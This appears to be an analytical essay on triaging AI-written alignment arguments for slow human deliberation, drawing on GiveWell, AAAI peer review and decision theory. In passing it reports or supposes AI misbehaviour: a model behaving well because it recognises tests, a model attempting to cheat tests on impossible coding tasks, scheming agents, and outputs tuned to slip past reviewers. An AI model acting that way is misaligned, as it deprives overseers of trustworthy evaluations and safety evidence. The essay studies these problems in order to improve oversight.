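# Choosing which AI-written arguments receive slow group deliberation

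## AI-written arguments and the shortage of time to examine them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The work includes both running experiments on existing models and making arguments about which risks matter most, whether test results justify releasing a model, what a funder should pay for next, or what it would mean for a machine to be an agent. AI systems can now write such arguments much faster than groups of people can examine them, so someone has to choose which ones to examine carefully. Possible grounds for the choice include an argument's influence on a funding or deployment decision, the expected gain from examining it, its novelty, and disagreement about it among the people or models that first looked for flaws.

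A conceptual output is an AI-written argument whose soundness no experiment or formal proof can settle. Suppose an AI agent writes a memo claiming that a laboratory should stop treating good behaviour in tests as evidence of safety, because a capable enough model would recognise the tests and behave well for that reason. The memo's advice depends on what a future model will do after release, which experiments cannot show, although they can measure how often today's models recognise a test.

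Group deliberation means that several people read an argument and then discuss it at length before giving a verdict. For example, a panel of six might study a memo separately, meet over several sessions, and then accept it, reject it or accept a weaker version. Screening is a quick first look, by people or by AI, used to rank the arguments. One researcher might skim every memo for five minutes and give it a mark out of ten. Triage is deciding which arguments receive group deliberation when not all can, for instance by sending the panel only the 20 memos with the highest marks.

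### Why experiments and proofs do not relieve the shortage

When a claim yields a prediction, people can often test it instead of discussing it at length. The shortage of time concerns claims that can't be tested this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, evaluators check whether a crisp metric improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", they ask looser questions, such as whether the experiment was well designed, whether the hypothesis fits the data, and whether the mathematics is correct, but data and formal methods constrain the answers. Carlsmith puts much alignment research in this second category, including experiments that test whether weak supervisors can draw out the abilities of stronger models.

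That leaves conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Within alignment, he names early proposals for supervising powerful AI, analyses of threats that nobody can yet test for, and overall safety strategies.

Whether an output counts as conceptual depends on how well evaluators can check it at the time, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Carlsmith excludes relativity, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. A forecast about AI does count, because it has a true answer that nobody can check yet. Arguments can also leave the category, as some ideas about deceptive models did when they went from pure theory to testable claims as models improved. An experiment may settle a conceptual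 argument in three years, but that is little help to a board that votes this month.

Formal proof is of limited use here. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises describe a real model, laboratory or government. In arguments about strategy, people usually disagree about whether the premises are accurate.

Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating conceptual research weak compared with its record in the sciences, because disagreement is widespread and hard to resolve. He grants that philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. A panel may therefore be better at distinguishing serious arguments from poor ones than at judging whether a serious argument is right.

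*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies individual tasks instead of fields. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state the rule. The Institute is concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Another is combining many findings into one estimate of risk, where unnoticed links between the findings can produce false confidence.

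Even work that looks entirely experimental involves fuzzy judgements. Someone who automates the search for bad behaviour in a model still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret a given transcript. More experiments bring more arguments about what the results mean, so automating experiments could lengthen the queue for deliberation.

In most sciences, later work corrects bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Alignment researchers cannot count on the same process. Their most serious mistake would be to judge a system safer than it is, and they might discover the mistake only after a developer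 had deployed a dangerous system.

The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot than human errors:

- Training optimises agents for human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An agent might, for example, give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
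- Agents share weights, data and training processes, which makes their work more correlated than the work of separate people.
- A larger volume of research leaves more room for hidden connections between results.
- Some arguments may rest on concepts that humans cannot follow.

These are reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has yet measured its size for conceptual outputs. The error rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from settings where checking is fairly easy. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Comparing how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI arguments requires questions with known answers. The paper proposes proxies, such as questions that only specialists can judge.

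The shortage matters more if alignment needs more conceptual work. Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think this is nearly the only kind of work that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require it. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers could build AI that matches top human alignment researchers without major untestable advances, and that such AI could then run experiments on evaluation itself. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers with AI help find them. Successful experiments would ease the shortage, but someone would first have to judge the safety case for those AI researchers, and Carlsmith regards that judgement as partly conceptual too.

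### What deliberation buys

Sixty hours of people's time is a lot to spend on one memo, but discussion can bring out a decisive point that most readers would miss alone. Controlled evidence for this comes from reasoning puzzles. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports an experiment with 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel that used the following puzzle. Paul looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Does a married person look at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, married Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that there is no way to know.

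Each student answered alone, gave a reason and rated their confidence. The students then formed 25 groups of three to five and discussed the puzzle until they agreed. Afterwards each student tried two similar puzzles alone. The researchers excluded three groups because they could not cleanly classify some answers, which left 87 students in 22 groups. Of these, 22% had the right answer before discussion and 63% after it.

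In 11 groups, at least one member started with the right answer, and all 11 groups ended with it. In five of them, one person persuaded the other members, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Confidence does not explain the result well, since in four of the 11 groups the most confident member had not started with the right answer. Understanding spread less widely than agreement. Of the 55 people whose groups reached the right answer, 31 went on to solve both follow-up puzzles.

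Reading an argument alone seems to achieve less than discussing it. In a companion experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed one written argument for the right answer to 166 people who had given the usual wrong one, and 39% changed their minds. The comparison is loose, because the participants were different and the groups were told to reach consensus. But it fits with *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, in which Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counter-intuitive right answer spread through large discussion groups but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. A panel that only collects separate verdicts would lose much of the benefit of discussion.

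Anyone who sees the answer to a puzzle of this kind can demonstrate it to the others. Conceptual questions often have no such answer, or none that a panel could recognise with certainty, and the evidence on them is thinner. Trouche and colleagues discuss problems on which experts have long disagreed; for some of these, arguments for the textbook answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it. They also expect groups to do no better than individuals when no member has the concepts the problem requires. In one of their own puzzles for ten-year-olds, the group often adopted the most confident child's answer even when it was wrong. It seems fair to infer that a decisive objection can spread through a panel once one member has found it, but the puzzle results do not measure how often panels would judge a strategy memo correctly.

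Who sits on the panel matters as well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves performance when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about something. Six colleagues who already hold the same view of a memo do not meet that condition. Organisations may also use too little deliberation. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, found across six studies that most people, including specialists, expect less from group discussion than it delivers. Hugo Mercier is an author of all three of these research papers, but other psychologists had found the basic effect earlier. In 1998 Moshman and Geil found that 70% to 80% of participants solved a well-known logic problem in groups, against 10% to 20% of people working alone.

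Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about the harder cases. They list structured deliberation as one way to improve human judgement of fuzzy tasks, but predict that such measures will probably not be enough, because human judgement is limited however well people organise it.

### The scale of the shortage

Academic peer review gives an idea of the volumes involved, in a field where reviewers can check much of the work against data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference. Roughly 23,000 remained after policy compliance checks, nearly twice the number reviewed a year earlier. The programme committee grew to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by programme chairs Jenkins and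 Taylor (2026), gives a lower count of nearly 26,000 submitted papers, each with at least two human reviews.

AAAI coped partly by screening papers. In the first phase, the organisers matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers, according to *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They could then reject papers with overwhelmingly negative feedback and focus on the stronger ones, which received additional reviewers.

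The conference also tried a much cheaper first look at papers, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). An AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. The reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents judged them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Respondents also complained that the system had trouble telling important flaws from minor ones, which is a problem for screening because ranking depends on that distinction. On the larger question of whether AI critics could replace people, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that four of six OpenAI models, all older ones, accepted nearly all of 137 papers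 from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

When the number of papers doubled, AAAI could triple its committee because it had a large community to recruit from. The submissions alone had more than 75,000 authors. But an increase in arguments written by AI agents adds no new human reviewers. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the related argument that progress in automated alignment research as a whole depends on building institutional capacity and is held back more by structural barriers than by a lack of intelligence.

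### An invented case

Suppose a research organisation runs AI agents that write 500 conceptual outputs a month on alignment, strategy and philosophy. Deliberating on one of them takes 60 person-hours, because six people each spend ten hours reading it, discussing it and reaching a verdict. If twelve people take turns on the panel and each give 100 hours a month, the organisation has 1,200 person-hours, enough for 20 deliberations. The panel therefore examines 4% of the outputs, and the other 480 are set aside at triage.

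Deliberating on all 500 arguments would take 30,000 person-hours a month, 25 times what the organisation has. If each person spent five hours on an argument instead of ten, the panel could examine 40 arguments, or 8%, though it might lose some of the back-and-forth that makes deliberation useful. Recruiting twelve more people would also raise the share to 8%. Either gain disappears once the agents write 1,000 arguments a month, and running more agents is far easier than finding more people who can judge a safety argument.

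The organisation will have some rule for choosing arguments even if it doesn't design one. If the panel took arguments in the order they arrived, a memo that could reverse next month's deployment decision would have about the same 4% chance of a hearing as one that couldn't affect any decision.

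## What makes an argument relevant to a decision

An argument is relevant to a decision if some verdict on it would change which option the decision-makers choose. To test this, a screener lists the decision, the people who will make it, and their options, then looks for a verdict that would move them from the option they would otherwise choose. If every verdict leads to the same choice, even a good argument is irrelevant to that decision.

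Suppose a laboratory's board will vote next month on whether to release a model to everyone, release it to selected customers, or wait three months. The board leans towards full release because the model passed its tests, but it will wait if the panel accepts the memo's claim that good behaviour in tests is no evidence of safety. If the panel rejects the claim, the board will go ahead, so the memo is relevant to the vote. If security staff then discover that outsiders could steal the model, and the board decides to wait until they fix the problem, the board will wait whatever the panel concludes. The memo is then irrelevant to this vote, though it may become relevant again in three months.

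The test should include only verdicts that the panel has a real chance of returning, because almost any wild claim would change a decision if a panel accepted it. The decision-makers must also be willing to act on the verdict, but they do not need to have read the argument.

GiveWell, a non-profit that researches charities and directs grants to them, has published records of which errors changed its decisions. In 2023 its staff looked for mistakes in their own case for four top charities. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that they had assumed 5–10% of young children would have mosquito nets without the campaigns GiveWell paid for, and that they now estimate about 25–30%. This correction cut the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25% but didn't change any grants. Correcting the estimated disease burden in Nigeria's Anambra state, however,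 led GiveWell not to renew a net campaign there. Staff could check both claims against data, so neither was a conceptual output, but the same test applies to conceptual outputs.

Relevance is easy to confuse with stakes, influence and general importance. Each can be present without the others, as these invented memos show.

| Property | A memo with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|
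| Decision relevance | A memo compares two nearly equal applicants for a $2,000 travel grant. The committee has not read it, but a verdict on it would tip the choice. |
| Stakes | A memo describes one more minor fault in a dangerous model. The board has not read it and has already decided, for other reasons, to hold the model back. |
| Influence | Committee members keep quoting a vivid memo in favour of a small grant renewal that they would have approved anyway. |
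| General importance | A memo offers a new account of what it would mean for a machine to be an agent. Philosophers might build on it for years, but nobody faces a decision that turns on it. |

Every memo about a dangerous release is high-stakes because the decision is, even if the memo could not change the outcome. An author can therefore make a memo look important just by attaching it to a serious decision.

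Judging relevance takes some skill, and AI models did it poorly in a trial that GiveWell ran in 2025. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff had models criticise the research behind six areas of grantmaking. Staff told the models to generate 20 to 30 criticisms, assess how far each would move the estimated cost-effectiveness, and keep the 15 with the most novelty and impact. Even after this filter, about 85% of the criticisms seemed unlikely to affect the bottom line or rested on a misunderstanding. By December 2025 the staff's informal impression was that about 30% were relevant, and newer models may do better.

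People could do this part of the screening fairly quickly. GiveWell's grantmakers took about an hour to review each batch, or four minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking 500 memos would take about 33 hours, less than 3% of the panel's 1,200 hours. The actual time would be longer, because a memo takes longer to read than a criticism and the grantmakers already knew the grants in detail.

### Ranking by influence

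An organisation could skip this test and rank memos by how much they already influence funders and boards. The US government does something similar with its own science. Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), federal agencies must obtain peer review of important scientific information before they release it. Stricter rules apply to "highly influential scientific assessments", for which the agency must publish the reviewers' names, instructions and reports, along with its own response. The Office limited the stricter rules to these assessments to keep the system from becoming too costly or rigid.

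According to the US Geological Survey's summary of the definitions, information is influential if an agency can reasonably determine that it has or will have "a clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private-sector decisions. An assessment is highly influential if its release could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it is of significant interest to several agencies.

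The case for treating AI-written arguments this way has three premises: errors in an argument do harm through the decisions people base on it, observers can tell which arguments have influence, and examining an influential argument can still change the outcome. If all three are true, the panel should give its 20 places to the memos that are now affecting the largest sums of money or the most consequential releases.

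Bad arguments cause harm mostly through decisions. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as checking that researchers have put off, and argues that it builds up only when someone carries an unexamined claim into a later claim or decision. A speculative memo does no such harm while everyone treats it as speculation. But decision-makers can also do harm by ignoring a sound argument, and a ranking by influence puts that argument last. While GiveWell took its malaria figures for Chad from a single source, a memo arguing that they were far too low would have scored close to zero on influence. Staff later compared sources, concluded that the figures were far too low, and directed more than $29 million in new funding to malaria programmes there.

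In defence of the ranking, the mistaken figures were themselves influential, and a panel examining them would have found the problem if someone on it knew the objection or could find it. Screeners can make this more likely by attaching to each influential memo any neglected memo that contradicts it. This does not help when a board relies on an assumption that nobody has written down, or when the people deciding cannot recognise the problem.

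People may not be able to observe an argument's influence in time for the panel to act. The surest sign of influence is that the decision went the argument's way, and by then the panel is too late. There are weaker signs earlier, such as how many board members opened a memo, whether the briefing papers quote it, and whether anyone has changed their stated opinion since reading it. The alternative is to forecast influence, which the words "will have" in the federal definition allow.

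GiveWell's experience gives some idea of how precise such forecasts are. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that about five staff spent two weeks on each charity. They then guessed that the problems they had found would lead to $5 million to $40 million in additional grants and stop a similar amount. GiveWell later estimated about $37 million in additional grants and $20 million in stopped ones. Both figures fall within the forecast, but the top of the range was eight times the bottom, and GiveWell itself made the forecast, took the decisions and estimated the effects.

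A memo's influence also depends on how persuasive it is. In GiveWell's 2025 trial, AI critics often gave precise figures without a solid basis, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness. A hurried board may well give more weight to a memo that contains such numbers. This partly supports the ranking, because a persuasive but unsound memo is a good use of the panel's time. Persuasiveness becomes a problem when two equally relevant memos compete for a place and the better-written one gets it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. If so, a panel may be least likely to find the flaws in the most persuasive memos.

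Examination may also come too late to affect the outcome. A board that has announced a launch date can still launch despite an unfavourable verdict. OMB expects agency officials to make the final decisions and regards reviewers' reports as rarely the only consideration. Influence therefore seems most useful for finding the claims a decision currently rests on. Someone still has to apply the relevance test to those claims and whatever contradicts them.

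### Reversibility and deadlines

Two arguments can be equally relevant and still differ in how much depends on examining them now. If a funder renews a grant each year, a mistake can cost one year's money and the good it would have done elsewhere. If a wrong choice does $1 million of harm a year, the total is $1 million when the funder catches it at the first renewal, but $20 million when nobody can undo it for twenty years. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot undo that choice because it cannot recall the copies.

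The option not to renew a grant protects a funder only if they learn something before the decision. GiveWell went back to one of its earlier vitamin A grants in Nigeria and found that its cost-effectiveness was significantly lower than first estimated. But a grant for work on the foundations of agency may produce no result that could count against the argument for it, so the funder may never find a reason to stop paying, even though they can stop at any time. The panel therefore has more reason to deliberate on the memos behind such grants than the word "renewable" suggests.

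Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. If the developer wrongly clears one generation for deployment, those agents go on to help assess their successors, so the mistake affects the evidence for every later decision as well as the outcome of the first.

Waiting is usually easier to undo than releasing, since a board that waits in May can release in August. Other things being equal, an argument for delay therefore needs less scrutiny than an equally strong argument for release. But if a three-month delay would let a careless competitor set the standard for an industry, waiting can't be undone either, and the panel should examine the argument for delay just as closely.

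Deliberation on a relevant argument is also useful only if it finishes before the decision is made. Suppose a deliberation takes three weeks from first reading to verdict, and three memos arrive on the same day. One concerns a board vote in ten days, one an irreversible release in eight weeks, and one a grant renewal in five months. The panel must start on the release memo within five weeks, and the grant memo can wait for a later month's selection. A full deliberation on the board memo would finish after the vote, so the organisation must either ask the board to postpone or let it vote on an unexamined argument.

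Celik and Al-Hashimi propose handling that last situation with "decision gates", points at which work stops until someone has examined the claims that the next stage depends on, or until an accountable person has explicitly accepted the unchecked ones. The board could still vote in ten days, but a named member would have to put on record that the board was relying on a memo nobody had examined. The gates would be stricter where errors would do more harm.

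OMB lets federal agencies skip peer review for time-sensitive health and safety determinations, so that review does not delay urgent findings. This makes sense for warnings, because a false alarm about a medicine usually does less harm than waiting a month to report a real danger. The same exemption would be a poor rule for an argument that a laboratory must release a model quickly, because the least reversible decisions would then skip review whenever they were rushed.

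### A premise shared by forty arguments

The relevance test can fail when screeners apply it to one memo at a time. For example, a laboratory's board might be deciding whether to end close supervision of its AI agents altogether, and plan to do so if most of the recommendations in forty memos look sound. Each memo recommends a small relaxation, such as letting an agent run code overnight or write to outside collaborators. All forty assume that an agent that behaves well on short tasks will behave well on long ones. Rejecting any one memo would leave 39 and not change the decision, so each memo fails the test, even though rejecting the shared assumption could undermine all forty.

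Screeners can solve this by tracing dependencies between arguments. They list the premises of each memo, match premises that mean the same thing in different words, and link premises to conclusions and conclusions to decisions. They can then apply the relevance test to the shared premise and, if it passes, send it to the panel as a separate item. That takes one deliberation, whereas examining the forty memos separately would take the panel two months.

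A premise can appear in many memos without being necessary to their conclusions, so counting its appearances is not enough. For each memo, the screener has to ask whether the conclusion would still hold without the premise. If 25 of the forty memos have independent support, rejecting the premise undermines only 15, and the board might still end close supervision. A premise that appears in three memos could matter more if all three are essential to a release.

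GiveWell's work on disease figures is an example of this kind. Its staff first noticed that they had relied too heavily on a single source for two estimates, child deaths across Nigerian states and malaria deaths in Chad. They guessed that the habit was widespread, checked other programmes and found more cases. By their estimate, comparing several sources led to about $34 million in grants they probably would not have made and stopped about $14 million that they probably would have. Most of the grant money affected by the whole search for errors was due to this one shared assumption.

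Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a permanent map of such links, which they call a topology. It connects questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and records where each came from and whether anyone has checked it. When someone revises an assumption, every claim that depends on it goes back for review. The map can also reveal groups of claims that support one another without any outside evidence. AI agents could draft the map, but people would have to correct it and control what counts as checked.

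Nobody has yet shown that this works. Celik and Al-Hashimi present it as a set of testable propositions. They warn that a polished diagram may make a weak argument look stronger than it is, and that recording a check may hide the fact that it was superficial. Keeping the map up to date also takes time. For conceptual outputs, the hardest part is probably identifying the premises that authors leave unstated. If the agents that draw the map use the same model as the agents that wrote the memos, they may leave the same premises unstated.

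### When sound results combine into a wrong conclusion

Shared premises can also make an overall conclusion wrong when every individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen in an overall safety assessment, which they treat as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the agent is not scheming. Someone who treats the ten as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But all ten may assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, all the evidence fails at once and the true risk is much higher.

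Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that before reading anything, the assessor thinks it equally likely that the agent is scheming or not. Each paper reports one test. An honest agent always passes. If the shared theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests detect nothing and a scheming agent always passes. The theory has a 20% chance of being wrong. A scheming agent's chance of passing any one test is therefore

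0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Suppose each paper correctly reports this figure, and the agent passes all ten tests. An assessor who assumes independence multiplies 0.6 by itself ten times, finds that a scheming agent would pass them all only 0.6% of the time, and puts the probability of scheming at about 0.6%. The correct calculation keeps the shared theory in view. A scheming agent passes everything if the theory is wrong, and otherwise passes with probability one half to the tenth power:

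0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.201.

The probability that the agent is scheming is then 0.201 / (0.201 + 1), or about 17%. That is nearly thirty times the first answer, even though none of the papers contains a mistake.

More papers of the same kind would barely lower the probability of scheming. Even a thousand passes would leave it at one in six, because the 20% doubt about the theory would remain. If group deliberation on the theory could justify reducing that doubt to 2%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 2%. In this example, one deliberation on the shared premise could lower the probability more than any number of further tests that rely on it.

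Real dependencies are harder to model. Besides the agents' common training, Bowkis and colleagues list reviewers with the same biases and research with shared methods and assumptions as sources of dependency. They point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so comparing papers in pairs will miss some links. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time, and a map of the dependencies drawn the month before would be out of date.

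GiveWell has met a milder form of the problem with programmes that prevent some of the same deaths. Staff estimate that programmes which indirectly prevent malaria deaths each reduce the cost-effectiveness of nets by about 5%, and that together they might reduce it by as much as 20%. They chose not to model the combined effect, because it was very uncertain and barely affected how health programmes ranked. Under the relevance test, that small effect on the rankings was a reason to leave out a known interaction. The same omission would be harder to justify in an assessment that decides whether a laboratory releases a powerful model, since a modest change in the estimated risk could move it across the threshold for release.

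The step that combines the evidence is therefore itself a conceptual output, and it needs group deliberation even if the panel has approved every part. Deliberating on it is difficult because an assessment may draw on hundreds of papers and each panel member has ten hours. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, which avoids the difficulty of combining many results but requires trusting the agent's choice. They also suggest having agents write a small set of new outputs that condense the whole body of research. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from this set, and its success would measure how much information the set had kept. A panel could read such a set, but the method is still a research proposal.

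### Considerations that would overturn the plan

Some arguments challenge the list of options itself. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour away to travel faster. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and the earlier fine-tuning is worthless. Bostrom calls an argument or idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts.

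An argument that a whole research programme makes things worse can fail the relevance test simply because it doesn't match any option on the board's agenda. For example, the board may be choosing only between full release, limited release and delay. Screeners can fix this by keeping the decision whether to continue the present strategy permanently on their list, and testing memos against it as well as against the month's votes.

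Crucial considerations can also reverse one another, which is a harder problem. Bostrom calls a sequence of considerations that point in opposite directions a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to fund a powerful technology such as nanotechnology. Funding looks good because the technology could be used in medicine and clean energy, then bad because it could be used for weapons. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it, so funding looks good again. But if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money only leaves less time to prepare. However, serious preparation may begin only after a large project starts, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so starting at once would allow more preparation. Superintelligent AI might remove the dangers if it came first, which favours opposing the funding. Yet open opposition would antagonise scientists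 whose cooperation matters more. Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the sequence ends after these six reversals.

A panel could judge any one of these arguments correctly and still recommend the wrong option, because the next argument would reverse that recommendation. Triage should therefore treat a ladder as a single item and give the panel all the known arguments together. Bostrom expects ladders to be more common where goals extend far beyond familiar experience, because nobody has feedback about the distant future comparable to what billions of people have learned from trying to live good ordinary lives. Much AI strategy also lacks such feedback. His examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how often a real plan meets a consideration that should overturn it.

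That frequency matters because AI agents can produce apparent crucial considerations with almost no effort. If 30 of the month's 500 memos claimed that the whole plan was mistaken, a ranking by claimed stakes would fill all 20 places with them. Bostrom advises assuming that a new argument changes a plan's expected value by less than it first appears to, since more such arguments keep turning up. Screeners could also require each memo to name the first decision that would change if it were right. They should accept "stop and find out" as an answer. The hiker with the broken compass has good reason to stop walking even before learning which way is north, and Bostrom also advises against hasty, irreversible steps.

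Bostrom also describes crucial consideration components, which are arguments or facts that change nothing on their own but have a substantial chance of becoming central to a crucial consideration once someone finds the missing piece. A memo that offers only such a component fails the relevance test when it arrives. Screeners can record it in a dependency map, note the claim that would make it decisive, and test it again if another memo supplies that claim.

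## The value of examining an argument before deciding

The relevance test identifies memos that could change a decision, but it does not rank them. If 100 of the month's 500 memos pass, the panel has places for only 20 of them. One way to select those 20 is to rank the memos by value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and the engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

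### The most that examination could be worth

Suppose a funder is considering a project because of an argument in a memo. Funding the project yields 30 units of value if the argument is sound and −20 if it is not. Not funding it yields 0. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the argument is sound, so the expected value of funding is

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10,

and a funder who has to choose now will pay. If an infallible adviser could first reveal whether the argument was sound, the funder would pay only when it was, and could expect

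0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The difference, 8, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In general, for options a, possible states of the world s and payoffs u(a, s),

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

E means the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ means the result of the best option. On the left of the minus sign, the funder learns the state and then picks the best option for it. On the right, the funder has to pick one option without knowing the state.

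With only two options, EVPI also equals the chance that the current choice is wrong times the loss if it is. Here there is a 40% chance that funding loses 20, so EVPI is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

A panel's deliberation can't be worth more than perfect information. So if the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for a memo is lower than the value of the hours a deliberation would take, a screener can set the memo aside without estimating how good the panel is.

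### What a fallible panel is worth

Now suppose the panel catches 70% of unsound arguments and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 memos like this one, 60 are sound and 40 are not. The panel accepts 54 sound memos and 12 unsound ones, and rejects 6 sound memos and 28 unsound ones. An accepted memo therefore has an 82% chance of being sound (54 out of 66), and a rejected one has an 18% chance (6 out of 34). Funding breaks even at 40%, so the funder pays after an acceptance and not after a rejection. The expected result is

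0.54 × 30 + 0.12 × (−20) = 13.8,

which is 3.8 better than choosing now. This gain is the expected value of imperfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer called it the expected value of sample information (EVSI), and for a verdict v the formula is

EVSI = Eᵥ[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | v)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

After hearing the verdict, the funder revises the probability that the argument is sound and picks the best option given that probability. The formula averages the expected value of that option over the possible verdicts and subtracts the expected value of the best option without a verdict.

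For a funder who would otherwise pay, the calculation has a shorter form. The panel saves 20 whenever it catches an unsound argument and forgoes 30 whenever it rejects a sound one:

0.4 × 0.7 × 20 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8.

Rejecting one sound argument in ten loses about a third of what the panel saves. If such losses exceed the savings, the panel is worth nothing, because a sensible funder would pay whatever the panel concluded.

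### High stakes with nothing to gain

A larger project might have payoffs ten times as big, 300 if the argument for it is sound and −200 if it is not. The funder is also more confident, putting the chance that the argument is sound at 0.95. Funding the project has an expected value of 275, and perfect information is worth 0.05 × 200 = 10, slightly more than for the small project.

The same panel, however, is worth nothing, because the funder would pay after either verdict. The panel would wrongly reject 9.5% of all such memos and correctly reject only 3.5%. A rejected argument would therefore still have a 73% chance of being sound, far above the 40% at which funding breaks even.

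High stakes therefore justify examining an argument only if the verdict is reliable enough, compared with the funder's confidence, to change the choice. For the large project, a panel that still caught 70% of unsound arguments would have to wrongly reject fewer than about 2.5% of sound ones for its rejections to change the funder's choice. If it wrongly rejected only 1%, the examination would be worth about 4.

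Multiplying both payoffs by the same number never changes whether a verdict matters, but raising only the possible loss can. If the project could not be undone and its failure meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 200, a rejection would be a reason not to fund it, even at 95% confidence. This happens only when the loss exceeds about 814.

For the small project, the value of the panel depends on the funder's starting confidence as follows.

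| Chance that the argument is sound | Choice without a panel | Value of perfect information | Value of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do not fund | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | Do not fund | 6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | Either | 12 | 7.2 |
| 60% | Fund | 8 | 3.8 |
| 80% | Fund | 4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | Fund | 1 | 0 |

The panel is most useful when an argument has a 40% chance of being sound, because the funder then has no reason to prefer either option. It is slightly less useful at 50%, because the funder already leans towards paying.

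### Gain per hour

A deliberation takes 60 person-hours, so the panel's gain of 3.8 on the small project is about 0.063 units per hour. Suppose three shorter memos each take 20 hours and offer a gain of 2, or 0.1 per hour. The panel could deliberate on all three in the same 60 hours and gain 6 instead of 3.8. Screeners should therefore rank memos by expected gain per hour and work down the list until the hours run out. If every deliberation takes 60 hours, ranking by total gain gives the same order.

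The panel could also vary how long it spends on each memo. Suppose a 20-hour deliberation on the funding memo would catch only 40% of unsound arguments and still wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. It would be worth 1.4, or 0.07 an hour. Continuing for the other 40 hours would add 2.4, or 0.06 an hour, so the panel should continue only if it could not gain more per hour by turning to a waiting memo.

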